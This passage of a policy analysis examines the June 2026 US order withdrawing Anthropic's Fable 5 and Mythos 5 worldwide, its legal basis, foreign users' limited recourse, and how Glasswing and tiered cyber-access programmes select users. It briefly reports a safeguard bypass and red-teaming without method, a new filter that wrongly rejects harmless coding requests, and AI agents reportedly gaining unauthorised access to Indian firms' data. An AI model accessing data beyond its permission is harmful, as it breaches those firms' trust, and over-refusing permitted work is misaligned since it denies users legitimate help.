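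This is a stronger protection than the board, because Microsoft neither owns nor operates Delos. A government would still have to move its systems during a crisis, and the software would become outdated without Microsoft's updates. The protection is weaker for AI, because Microsoft promised copies of its own code, and the parameters of a closed model belong to the model's maker. A government could keep using an open-weight model after the move. Abu-Ltaif and Bullwinkel (2026) mention in *One year on* that customers can already run AI models on their own machines, fully disconnected from Microsoft if they like.

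### Events since the promises

Abu-Ltaif and Bullwinkel, two Microsoft executives, reviewed the commitments in April 2026 and did not mention any order to suspend European services. Microsoft seems not to have had to act on its promise to litigate yet.

In September 2025 Microsoft also disabled some services to a unit of Israel's defence ministry, after an investigation by The Guardian and an internal review. In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Smith (2025) told employees that Microsoft is "not a government or a country" and decides for itself what to offer its customers. A promise to fight government orders does not protect a customer when Microsoft itself decides to withdraw a service.

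The other event concerned data. *Netherlands* (2026), a summary of Dutch press reports, describes how Microsoft gave the US House of Representatives internal documents that named Dutch regulators. The House had subpoenaed the documents for an inquiry into European rules for online platforms. Microsoft has also promised to challenge government demands for its European customers' data where it has a legal basis, but that promise may well not cover these documents, which were Microsoft's own emails and minutes from its dealings with the regulators. The Dutch state secretary for digital affairs summoned the American ambassador in response, but Congress already had the names.

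## The June 2026 order that withdrew two Anthropic models worldwide

Unlike Khan and Nayara, who lost services because a government had put them on a sanctions list, the people who lost Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 12 June 2026 were on no list, and nobody had accused them of anything. Howard Lutnick, the US Commerce Secretary, had written to Anthropic that afternoon. Most customers learned of the withdrawal from a post on the company's website.

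### The letter and the shutdown

According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and several private testers spent weeks attacking Fable's safeguards before its release on 9 June. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) cites a person close to the company as saying the government also approved the release.

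Then researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, reported a way around some of those safeguards. According to Tech Policy Press, officials heard of the finding through Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) quotes no documents but cites an administration official who said the government first tried to get Anthropic to pause the release and turned to export controls when that failed. In *The Anthropic episode* (2026), the law professor Théodore Christakis mentions a reported ninety-minute ultimatum.

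The letter reached Anthropic at 5:21pm Eastern Time on Friday, which was 11:21pm in Lyon. Until further notice, Anthropic needed an individual licence before any export, re-export or transfer of the models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to the letter's main sentence as given in Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for breaches.

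Many of Anthropic's engineers were foreign persons, so the company needed a licence to let them keep using the model they worked on. Read literally, the order also covered an American using Fable from a hotel in Lyon, since Lyon is a destination outside the United States.

Anthropic could have kept serving Americans in the United States if it had been able to identify them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time and that the order took effect immediately, so it switched both models off for everyone. Older models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available, so the Lyon firm would have kept a working assistant unless its software called Fable automatically. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5* (2026) advised companies to search their internal tools for such connections.

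The government said the bypass opened up hacking abilities that hostile foreign services could exploit, while Anthropic said it was narrow and gave users nothing they couldn't get from other public models. The letter named a risk of diversion to military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia, but Anthropic said the letter contained no specifics and that officials had presented their evidence only orally.

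### Eighteen days of talks

Anthropic's technical staff spoke with US officials almost every day after the letter, according to Reuters' source, and on Monday 15 June they went to the Commerce Department. The day before, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including some at Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions.

On 18 June four members of the House, two Democrats and two Republicans, sent Lutnick twelve questions in a letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They asked for his legal authority, his evidence and his criteria for restoring access, with answers due by 26 June. On 26 June Lutnick sent a letter to Anthropic rather than to the members.

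Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes that second letter. The letter removed the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for organisations named in an annex, their foreign employees, and Anthropic's own foreign staff. Fable 5 remained restricted, and Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time". Anthropic described the recipients as US organisations. A French analyst could therefore use Mythos 5 if she worked for a listed American bank, but not if she worked for a bank in Paris.

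On 30 June the Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models, and Fable returned to users around the world the next day. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports that Lutnick listed Anthropic's undertakings in return, which were to look for and address security risks, cooperate with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick could reimpose the restrictions if Anthropic fell short or if circumstances changed.

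Anthropic had also trained a new filter, which it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The filter also rejects harmless coding requests more often, which affects foreign users even though they had no part in the settlement. In the same announcement, the company promised US agencies earlier access to new models, prompt warnings about serious bypasses, and computing power for their tests. It hoped this might begin a template for global coordination, but it made these promises only to the US government.

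Lutnick's stated reasons for ending the order all concern Anthropic's conduct towards Washington, but other pressures probably helped. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein 2026) pointed out early on that the government had its own motive to settle, because a long ban could shake confidence in the American AI industry. Foreign complaints may have added to that worry. But no condition in the settlement addresses those complaints, and foreign partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for sharing Mythos with organisations that defend computer networks, were still waiting for access when Fable came back.

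### Who was heard and who was told

The Commerce Department made the decision without the review that an ordinary licence application gets. S&P Global reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, told a House committee in July that is-informed letters do not require formal sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments. This matters to allies because their embassies would normally take a complaint to the State Department. When a member of Congress asked about Jassy's reported call to the White House, Kessler would neither confirm nor deny it but said the letter "wasn't based on a phone call".

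Amazon raised the alarm and later helped to review the evidence. Anthropic got a short warning, then daily access to officials. As far as Christakis could establish, foreign governments were neither consulted nor notified. *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute was evaluating the models when it lost access to them. Lutnick was travelling with President Trump to the G7 summit in France when the text of his letter came out, so allied leaders could at least ask about it in person. Foreign customers received the same public statement and apology as American ones.

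On the first night, the official who spoke to Axios said that the model had to stay locked down until the US government's own national-security apparatus was hardened, perhaps within a few weeks. This suggests that US security set the timetable. Canadian and German agencies also had networks to harden, and the order took away a tool that some allied defenders were using to do so.

### The two provisions in the letter

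Lutnick cited a section of the Export Control Reform Act and a BIS regulation, and neither fits easily.

This section of the U.S. Code has two stages. First, the President leads a process across several departments to identify emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The process must consider how far other countries have developed the same technology and whether a control would work, and it must include a notice and comment period. Second, the Commerce Secretary controls these technologies, if necessary through interim controls "such as by informing a person that a license is required". According to an export-control expert cited by Reuters, Commerce had never used this power before.

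If nobody had taken Fable and Mythos through the first stage, it is hard to see what the interim control could apply to. The four House members asked about this but cited the wrong paragraph. Commerce could reply that an interim control is useful because the full process takes too long, and a judge might have some sympathy with that. But the text refers to technology already "identified". The Secretary must also consider which countries the United States restricts and who would use the technology, and a requirement that treats every country and every foreigner alike doesn't obviously reflect either factor.

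The published regulation lets BIS tell a company that it needs a licence where there is an unacceptable risk of diversion to a "military-intelligence end use". It lists Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia and Venezuela, plus embargoed countries. That end use includes developing, operating or repairing certain military items to support an armed service's intelligence arm, so hacking with Fable would count only if someone could connect it to such an item.

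Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) says that BIS normally uses is-informed letters for exports to specific parties in China. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave BIS some factual basis for concern about foreign military intelligence, but found no precedent for a licence requirement covering every foreign person on that ground.

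The government's best defence of such a wide control may be Anthropic's own explanation for the shutdown. If the company could not tell a French lawyer from a Russian officer using a French address, a control limited to Russians would have stopped very few Russian users. This justifies a wide control until the company can verify users' identities, but it doesn't explain why nobody exempted organisations whose identity was beyond doubt, such as Britain's testing institute.

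The choice of regulation could also have hurt licence applicants, because BIS reviews applications under it with a presumption of denial. The rule was written for suppliers to Russian and Chinese intelligence, but officials following its text would have applied the same presumption if Anthropic had sought a licence on behalf of the Lyon firm.

### Whether a prompt is an export

Both provisions apply only to an export, re-export or transfer. Lutnick took the broad view that access to a model is itself an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the letter imposed the requirement on the two models by name and did not mention particular outputs.

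BIS's earlier view that cloud services are not exports comes from a series of advisory letters. BIS (2009) answered a company that asked how the rules applied to renting out computing capacity. According to the lawyer DeButts (2014), the answer was that the service is not subject to the rules as long as the provider does not export controlled software or technology. BIS (2014) dealt with customers who use all of a program's features in the cloud without ever downloading it. The Lyon firm uses Claude this way. DeButts concluded that providers could serve such customers abroad without export authorisation. Mayer Brown counts a third letter, from 2011, and reports that all three are still on the BIS website and that companies rely on them widely.

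This case differs from those because a frontier model may supply knowledge the customer never had, whereas a cloud customer in 2009 brought his own program and could in principle have run it elsewhere. Commerce could also point to distillation, in which someone puts a huge number of questions to a model and trains a copy on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese laboratories of this.

Harvard Law Review's essay finds the distillation argument weak. BIS said in a 2016 rule that potential access to a technology does not count as releasing it. The bureau also leaves compiled software out of the deemed-export rule, even though a determined engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. By the same reasoning, the possibility of distillation probably doesn't make a chatbot session a release.

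The House's January vote for the Remote Access Security Act also suggests that BIS lacked this power. The vote is decent evidence of what many legislators believed in 2026, but weaker evidence of what Congress meant in 2018. American judges are generally wary of using a later bill that never became law to interpret an older statute.

Rozenshtein, writing three days after the order and before its text was public, thought a control on the models' parameters would have fit the law most cleanly. Such a control would not have affected the Lyon firm, but it would have restricted Anthropic's foreign researchers, including some of the people best able to fix the fault. The worldwide ban on access was the most doubtful part of the letter and the part that affected nearly all of the foreigners.

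### What foreigners could demand

Most US agencies work under the Administrative Procedure Act, which generally requires them to publish a draft of a new rule, take comments and explain their decision. People harmed by an agency's action can ask a judge to set it aside as arbitrary or unlawful. Foreign companies use these procedures too.

Export control is outside that system. Section 4821 of the U.S. Code states that functions under the export-control part of the 2018 Act "shall not be subject to" the provisions on rulemaking, hearings and judicial review, with two exceptions concerning the procedure for imposing penalties. BIS invited comments on the Diffusion Rule, though those rulemaking provisions did not require it to.

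The exemption applies to foreigners and Americans alike, so Anthropic could not insist on the ordinary procedures either. But Anthropic had other ways to be heard because it had staff in Washington and a model that the government wanted to test. In his letter, Lutnick told Anthropic to apply, so a foreign customer could not even start the licensing process.

Besides the comment period for emerging technologies, the Act requires the President to notify two congressional committees before amending the export regulations. A private letter does not amend the regulations, so even those committees apparently had no right to advance warning.

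The previous export-control statute had the same exemption. The U.S. Code's *Administrative procedure and judicial review* shows that it also declared an intent to give the public, where practicable, a meaningful chance to comment on new controls before they took effect. The corresponding section of the 2018 Act has no such declaration. In 1991 the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises on agency procedure, called the exemption unnecessary and recommended repealing it. It also favoured court review, designed to put little strain on foreign policy. Congress nevertheless included the exemption in the 2018 Act.

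Allied governments have one formal role. When the United States identifies an emerging technology under the 2018 Act, the Secretary of State must propose it to the multilateral export-control regimes, groups of countries that agree on common lists of controlled goods. If a regime hasn't listed the technology after three years, US officials may consider whether to keep their own control. Allies that decline to copy an American control may therefore prompt a review of it, but only after three years, and the order on Fable lasted eighteen days.

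Agencies can also reconsider their own decisions. *Judicial Review of Export Control Determinations*, by Pinkert and Blanford, describes internal agency review under the earlier statute, along with review by the courts. In this case, an internal review would have gone back to the department whose head had signed the letter.

### Legion LegalTech v. United States

Despite section 4821, a plaintiff can still argue in court that an official went beyond what the statute allows or violated the Constitution, though judges set a high bar for the first argument. Foreigners abroad have a weaker constitutional argument, since the Supreme Court held in 2020 that foreign organisations operating abroad have no rights under the US Constitution.

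The company that did sue, Legion LegalTech of San Jose, California, was American. It makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers, built on Anthropic's models, and some of its developers are Canadians working from Canada. On 23 June it asked a federal court in Washington to set the order aside. Its complaint, quoted by The Next Web, described the harm as "immediate, irreparable, and existential". Legion claimed a contractual right to use Fable, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026). It also argued that the order exceeded the Export Control Reform Act and the emergency-powers statute behind most US sanctions, and that it violated the Administrative Procedure Act. Section 4821 was a direct obstacle to the last claim.

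Legion also argued that Congress had forbidden the government to block "informational materials", a protection meant for things like books and films. According to the Harvard Law Review essay, the export regulations lack this limit. But the section of the 2018 Act that Lutnick cited includes it by cross-reference, so Legion's argument may have been stronger than it looked. No court has decided whether a model's answers are informational materials.

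Legion dropped the case after access returned, before any judge had ruled on the order. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) reports that one of Legion's lawyers said the case had been about whether an agency could shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process". Legion might have continued the case by arguing that Lutnick could reimpose the order at any time, but a small company with its service restored had little reason to pay for more litigation.

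Nayara's petition in Delhi ended in much the same way, with Microsoft restoring the service and the law left untested. But Microsoft was a supplier with no official power. The US government could end the lawsuit by lifting its order and still be free to issue another. Kessler told the House committee in July that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they stay out of the government's voluntary testing scheme.

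### A kill switch against Europe?

Many European politicians saw the order as an attack on European users. Philippe Latombe, a French member of parliament, called it a clear case of a "kill switch" and said it refuted those who had thought Washington would never order such a cut-off. French politicians from Jordan Bardella on the far right to Jean-Luc Mélenchon on the left concluded that France depended too much on American technology. A European Commission spokesperson said the case illustrated the need for technological sovereignty but added that measures should not discriminate against partners.

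Christakis, who teaches at Grenoble, shares much of the anger but thinks this reading is wrong. The government reportedly began by asking Anthropic to withdraw the models for everyone, including Americans, and seems to have been satisfied when that happened. He argues that the government singled out foreigners because export control was the only tool available. Export control law can restrict what foreign persons receive but gives no obvious power over an American using an American model at home.

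He considers the alternatives. Emergency economic powers require a declared emergency that originates largely abroad. The Defense Production Act is meant for directing and prioritising production, so it would be a strange way to recall a product. No agency can recall software the way the Food and Drug Administration can act against a medicine. He also notes that in the 1990s the United States restricted exports of strong encryption but left Americans free to use it.

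Christakis is persuasive that officials did not intend to hurt Europe. The order also took the models from American banks and hospitals, so it would have been a poor way to do that. A feud between the administration and Anthropic is a more plausible hidden motive, since the Pentagon had blacklisted the company earlier in the year after it refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. If that was the motive, the harm to European users was incidental.

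His claim that the block fell on Americans "exactly as" on Europeans is weaker. It holds only for the first two weeks, and only because Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality. The order itself didn't bar Americans in the US from using either model. A company with a reliable nationality check could have complied by cutting off only foreigners, and the episode gives model makers a commercial reason to build one. From 26 June, American organisations on the list had Mythos again, while foreign Glasswing partners did not.

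Christakis also objected that nationality is a poor measure of danger. The order did nothing to stop an American cybercriminal but shut out a French engineer defending a hospital. He attributes this to the tool officials used, but they were free to exempt trusted foreigners, and on 26 June they exempted those who worked for American organisations.

If Washington had aimed the order at Europe, the Lyon firm's risk of another cut-off would rise and fall with trade disputes, and European diplomats could try to reduce it. On Christakis's reading, any alarming report about a model could lead to the next cut-off, whatever the state of relations with France. He blames the lack of proper procedures and wants better ones before it happens again.

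### What customers' contracts gave them

Like public law, customers' contracts would have offered them little protection. Three days after the shutdown, Solicitors Journal (2026), a magazine for English lawyers, examined the contractual position using a Queen Mary University of London study of AI companies' standard terms. Besides the usual right to suspend customers for legal reasons, some providers reserve the right to change their list of supported countries during the contract. The terms often treat a government order as force majeure, an event beyond the provider's control that excuses it from performing. The customer usually has to keep paying.

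Where the terms mention export control at all, they tend to make the customer promise to comply. This is odd for a hosted model, because the provider holds the model and receives the letter from BIS.

Large customers can sometimes negotiate better terms. The magazine suggests that they ask for proper notice, a duty on the provider to work around the disruption, the right to leave without penalty if the best model disappears, or a lower fee while they have to use a weaker one. These terms would not have kept Fable running in Lyon, since no customer can reasonably ask a provider to break the law, but they would have determined who paid for the eighteen days. For firms too small to negotiate, the magazine advises against building a critical process around a single model.

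## How the first users of restricted models are chosen

The order of 12 June took two models away from existing users, but a maker can also limit a model to a few users from the start. Anthropic had been doing this since 7 April 2026, when it announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding software flaws that the company did not plan to release it generally. Under Project Glasswing, announced the same day, selected organisations could use the model to find and repair flaws in their own systems before attackers had a similar model.

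Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The model also found a flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, in a line of code that automated tools had run five million times without catching the problem. Someone attacking a bank would want the same ability, so the choice of first users mattered a great deal to those not chosen.

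### The first fifty

Anthropic named eleven partners besides itself. Three run large clouds (Microsoft, Google and Amazon Web Services), three sell network or security products (Palo Alto Networks, CrowdStrike and Cisco), and two design chips (Nvidia and Broadcom). The others are Apple, the Linux Foundation and the bank JPMorgan Chase. All eleven have their headquarters in the United States. Anthropic also admitted more than 40 unnamed organisations that build or maintain critical software, and offered up to $100 million in free use. The Indian Express' *Project Glasswing* (2026) places this first group in the US and Britain. Maintainers of open-source software could apply for access, but Fortune (2026) describes Glasswing as invitation-only.

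There is a good argument for giving American software companies access first. When Microsoft repairs a flaw in Windows, the repair also reaches a firm in Lyon that uses Windows, even if that firm has no access to the model. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude's cyber restrictions for verified defenders*, the programme's partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities in their systems between April and July.

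The argument is weaker for banks, which also run payment and account software written by their own staff or contractors. No American vendor will check that code for them. JPMorgan Chase could check its own code from April, and so could Bank of America, according to a source cited by the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3. FStech's *Deutsche Bank chief downplays fears over Anthropic's Mythos* reported that senior banking and regulatory sources in Europe knew of no European institution with access.

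### European banks ask for access

Joachim Nagel, president of Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank, argued that all relevant institutions should have technology like Mythos "to avoid competitive distortions" (Bloomberg, *Mythos Access Must Be Granted on Level Playing Field, Nagel Says*, 2026). Michael Theurer, the Bundesbank's chief supervisor, raised a security concern, telling Reuters journalist Becker on 29 April that banks could not test which weaknesses Mythos would find in their systems unless they could use it. He wanted the European Commission and national governments to make an official request to the company, "or rather the United States".

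The Next Web reported that the White House had spent several weeks blocking Anthropic's proposal to admit roughly 70 more organisations. This was a month before the executive order and the export-control letter of June, so officials were already influencing who got access before either was issued.

Some bankers accepted the restriction. Deutsche Bank's chief executive said everyone was trying to get access but that it was right to limit it for now. Each extra user increases the risk that someone will steal or misuse the model, and banks have as much to lose from that as anyone.

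Anthropic's replies reached the banks indirectly. On 21 April, Reuters' *Anthropic plans to provide Mythos access to European banks soon, sources say* (2026) cited three people familiar with the plan. One of Antena 3's sources expected access within days, another within days or weeks, after safety checks. Four weeks later the banks were still waiting, according to Payment Expert's *Anthropic briefs FSB as European banks remain locked out* (2026). Anthropic had meanwhile agreed to brief the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators across the major economies, through its chair, Bank of England Governor Andrew Bailey. Supervisors can learn from a briefing what kind of attack to expect, but not where the flaws are in a particular bank's code.

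European law did little to help banks get access to Mythos. Under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, the European Central Bank can order the largest euro-zone lenders, which it supervises, to run simulated attacks on their own systems. The trade publication ActuIA's *AI & Banks* points out that the act does not oblige supervisors to obtain the tools for such tests. A bank could therefore have to answer its supervisor's questions about Mythos without being able to try it.

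By the end of May, the Commission was doing roughly what Theurer had advised. Bloomberg's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026) reported that officials were travelling to San Francisco to ask for access, though a final decision would probably need further approval.

### The June expansion

On 2 June Anthropic announced that it would add about 150 organisations based in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says Anthropic had worked closely for several weeks with its partners, the security industry, open-source maintainers and the US government. Conversations with governments had also informed the expansion, so the European and Indian requests may have had some influence. Each new organisation had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access.

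A successful attack on the code of any of the newcomers could be catastrophic. For most partners, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. This standard favours a company whose software runs in thousands of hospitals over a mid-sized bank, even if the bank would use the model well.

Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) reports that Anthropic declined to name the added groups, and puts the new total at about 200. Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries* reproduces a press report listing 14 countries, including France, Germany, Italy, India, Japan and South Korea. The list omits Poland, but it is shorter than Anthropic's own count of countries, so a Polish organisation may have received access. The EU's cybersecurity agency received access at about the same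 time, according to PYMNTS's *EU and White House Met on Anthropic Access Following Ban*.

The users' names are kept secret for security, since attackers could use a list of them to choose targets. But the secrecy also means that a bank in Frankfurt cannot compare its case with those that succeeded. Under the Diffusion Rule, Polish officials could at least see that Germany had better terms.

The newcomers were to receive Mythos Preview. Its successor, Claude Mythos 5, came out a week later for selected partners, and the Commerce Department's order of 12 June named Mythos 5. Some reports refer only to "Mythos", but an organisation cleared for Mythos Preview, the April model, did not necessarily have Mythos 5. On 26 June the department eased the order on Mythos 5 for American organisations.

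### India's requests, April to November

Indian companies were among the first to ask Anthropic for access to Mythos. Bloomberg's *Nervous Indian Fintechs Push Anthropic for Access to Mythos* (2026) reported that the payment firms One97 Communications, Razorpay and Pine Labs had pressed for early access by 17 April. The Mainstream's *India seeks early access to Anthropic's Mythos AI to strengthen cyber defence* reported that Nasscom, the software industry's trade body, had asked for a place in Glasswing to make Indian firms more resilient. Nasscom had a strong case by Anthropic's own standard, because Indian companies write and maintain software for businesses worldwide.

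In April India's finance minister, Nirmala Sitharaman, told banks to take precautions against a model they could not use. Indian officials then raised the issue of access with both Anthropic and Washington. Business Standard's *Govt's cybersecurity efforts get Anthropic's Claude Mythos boost* reports that Nasscom and the IT ministry met Anthropic a few weeks before the June expansion.

Government agencies got more access than industry. The Indian Express understood that four had received it, including the national computer emergency response team (CERT-In) and the centre that protects critical infrastructure. Myind's *India secures early access to Anthropic's powerful Mythos AI for critical sectors* (2026) said that fewer than ten Indian organisations had access and that the major IT services companies were not among them. Business Standard's sources thought that some of these companies might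 have limited access for small research teams.

A month later the agencies' access seemed less certain. S. Krishnan, the IT ministry's top official, said on 3 July that India was talking with American counterparts to join Glasswing (IANS, *India in talks with US to access Anthropic's AI model*, 2026). Ten days later he said a formal process was still being negotiated and called US export restrictions a hurdle (IANS, *India Seeks Anthropic's Mythos AI for Cybersecurity Boost*, 2026).

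The June reports may have described agencies that Anthropic had selected but that had not yet passed its security checks. Alternatively, the order of 12 June may have interrupted a nearly complete arrangement. Either would fit the dates, and Krishnan did not explain the difference. He did make clear that India was by then negotiating with both the US government and Anthropic.

While India waited for Mythos, CERT-In set up a "war room" to test code with other models. According to the first IANS report, existing models could carry out 60 to 70% of the testing. The estimate in the second report was that they had 60 to 70% of Mythos's capabilities. These claims differ because a model that completes most of the tests may still miss the flaws that only Mythos would find, which are the ones India wanted Mythos for.

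In early November, seven months after the first requests, a senior official confirmed that CERT-In had recently received access. The Indian Express' *Centre's key cybersecurity agency secures access to Anthropic's Mythos AI model* does not specify which version. CERT-In was keeping its experiments small to avoid sending sensitive government and infrastructure data to servers it did not control.

The agency had reasons to be cautious. It had recently disclosed that AI agents had gained unauthorised access to Indian firms' data, and the newspaper reported that the agents belonged to Anthropic and OpenAI. The newspaper also cited a June report in the Financial Times that Anthropic was helping the US National Security Agency use Mythos for offensive hacking. An agency that uploads a power-grid controller's code to find its weak points also reveals them to the model's host. Anthropic's consent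 was therefore not enough for India to use the model fully.

### The US government joins the selection

On the day of the June expansion, President Trump signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity. According to Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), a law firm, the order encourages but does not require developers to give the government and "trusted partners" early access to new models. Under the terms quoted by Mondaq, participating developers would let the government examine a model for 30 days before release and would work with it to "select trusted partners" for early access. The order expressly creates no licence requirement for releasing a model.

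The scheme's voluntary form protects developers from a new licensing system, but it leaves an excluded bank with nothing to contest, because a company and officials only discuss who should be on a list. Under licensing, an official would make a decision that the bank could identify and perhaps contest. Another legal commentary on Mondaq casts doubt on whether the scheme is voluntary in practice, since a company that stays out risks national-security scrutiny and damage to its reputation. Anthropic's experience ten days later will have made that warning more persuasive.

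According to Rubin, Gass and colleagues (2026), lawyers at Latham & Watkins, the order also gave agencies until 1 August to design the framework and directed them to set up an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse, the White House effort known as Gold Eagle. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) lists Gold Eagle among the coordinated efforts to fix vulnerabilities that the company supports. Foreigners can benefit from such an effort without belonging to it when it fixes software they use, but they have less control over which software is fixed first. Rubin and colleagues report that the order prioritizes government systems and critical infrastructure, including better tools for state and local authorities.

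The first users of GPT-5.6 were chosen in a similar way. The administration had reportedly asked for a staggered release, and OpenAI gave the model first to a small group of partners whose names it shared with the government. In July, the press reported that the White House was picking the recipients, which the White House denied.

The two accounts could both be true. If a company submits a list of first users and waits for objections before releasing the model, officials can honestly say they didn't write the list, and the company can honestly say it couldn't have used a different one. A foreign applicant left off the list would need to know whether OpenAI or the US government had excluded it to know which one to lobby.

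Piracy Monitor, a small trade site, reports in *US framework finalized, for testing AI platforms' ability to run cyber attacks* that the Office of the National Cyber Director reportedly briefed companies including Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Meta on the latest draft on 4 August. The briefing gave companies another opportunity to influence the process. According to the site, the framework would also affect how companies release new models for export. Foreign customers had no comparable invitation to comment, though they had one for the Diffusion Rule.

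### The three tiers since October

Anthropic widened access again in August and October. From 21 August, its Enterprise customers could have Mythos 5 scan their own code through a separate product, Claude Security. They received a list of flaws and suggested repairs but could not give the model instructions, which makes it much harder to use as a weapon. This gave firms much of what they had wanted from a place in Glasswing.

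On 6 October Anthropic merged Glasswing with its Cyber Verification Program, through which security professionals could already apply for fewer automatic blocks on their work. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes three tiers, which all include Mythos models from 5.1 onwards but differ in what the safeguards let a user do.

| Tier | Examples of permitted work | Who can apply | Approved users | Target for a decision |
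|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Analysing malware, responding to attacks, confirming that a flaw is real | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised simulated attacks, writing attack tools | Organisations | Up to 75 | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | Up to 25 | None |

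The tiers differ greatly in practice. Help Net Security reports that Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5.5 on ten multistage hacking challenges, with five attempts at each. Without the programme, the safeguards blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt. With Defense Access, they blocked 46 at some point, and the other four succeeded. With Red Team Access, they blocked none, and the model completed 34. Defense Access, the easiest tier to get, would therefore be of limited use to a bank that wants to know whether an intruder could get through its network.

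### A French bank applies

Suppose a bank in Paris wants access for three teams: one that responds to incidents, one that attacks the bank's own systems to test them, and one that tests the systems it uses for interbank transfers. According to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), a help page for applicants, one administrator applies for the whole organisation, giving its legal name, address and business registration number and describing its security work.

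For the first team, the bank must confirm that it takes basic precautions, such as using multi-factor login and replacing access keys at least every seven days. The second team also needs background checks, company-controlled devices and evidence of competence. The bank could submit a certificate under the international security standard ISO/IEC 27001 and its testers' professional qualifications. It could meet these requirements as easily as an American bank could, and Anthropic itself would review the evidence.

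Running an important payment system does not by itself qualify the third team. The bank must also show that it is authorised to attack the system and explain what it needs to do that Red Team Access would not allow. Anthropic then reviews the application "in depth in collaboration with the US government". The help page does not name the agency involved, explain what happens if the agency disagrees with Anthropic, or give the applicant a way to contact the agency. The review has no deadline, and the bank keeps any lower tier it qualifies for in the meantime.

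Organisations already in Glasswing avoid this review for the models they use now, because Anthropic moves them to the top tier without reapproval. This favours the early American partners, but it also helps any foreign partners that had access by October.

Anthropic lists general grounds for refusing an application. Some concern things that a French bank, for example, could change, such as poor evidence of who it is or weak security controls. Others concern its country. Anthropic considers the local legal environment, which the bank can't change, and the risk that somebody diverts the model's abilities or compels the bank to hand over access. The company gave a similar reason in 2025 for barring Chinese-controlled firms.

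Anthropic is also more cautious about applicants that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. This is reasonable for a tool that can be used for attack as well as defence, but it is somewhat inconsistent with the National Security Agency's reported use of Mythos. It could also affect agencies such as India's cybercrime centre, part of the home ministry, which was among those that reportedly received access in June.

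If Anthropic refuses, it notifies the bank by email, and the bank can apply again after seven days, preferably with stronger evidence. The help page mentions no appeal to a different reviewer and no guarantee that the bank will be told which ground applied. Anthropic can also withdraw access later, at its sole discretion, if it sees activity that violates its policies.

A French court would probably be little help to the bank, because a company can usually choose its customers and the bank would have no contract for the tier it had failed to get. An American court would have no government decision to examine if officials had only advised Anthropic. Even a formal refusal under export-control law would fall outside the ordinary rules on judicial review.

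The bank could still ask the French government to take up its case in Washington, as India did. Anthropic says it is working with the US government to make more organisations abroad eligible. In April the company suggested that an independent body of businesses and governments might eventually take over Glasswing's work, but six months later applicants to the top tier still had to satisfy Anthropic and US officials.

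## Allied governments' request for trusted-partner status

A French bank that Anthropic turns away can ask its government to raise the matter with the US government. Several governments did this at the same time in June 2026. The Commerce Department issued its order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on a Friday, and the Group of Seven (G7) leaders opened a three-day summit in Evian-les-Bains, France, the following Monday. Britain had already lobbied on its own over the weekend.

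### Britain's request for an exemption

Prime Minister Keir Starmer asked for a "carve-out" for British people and companies, according to a New York Post report reposted by the blog Awesome Capital (2026). An unnamed Trump administration official told the newspaper that exempting any country, even a G7 ally, would be "completely illogical". The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban* put the chances of an exemption at zero. City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* traces that estimate to a single source cited by the Telegraph, and adds that officials thought any rollback would more likely be global.

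No official refused the request on the record, but events supported these reports. Britain got no exemption, and on 30 June the department lifted the controls worldwide.

The official's reasoning is partly persuasive, because Anthropic could not check its users' nationality. But when the department restored access to Mythos 5 for a list of American organisations on 26 June, it could just as logically have done the same for a list of British banks and hospitals.

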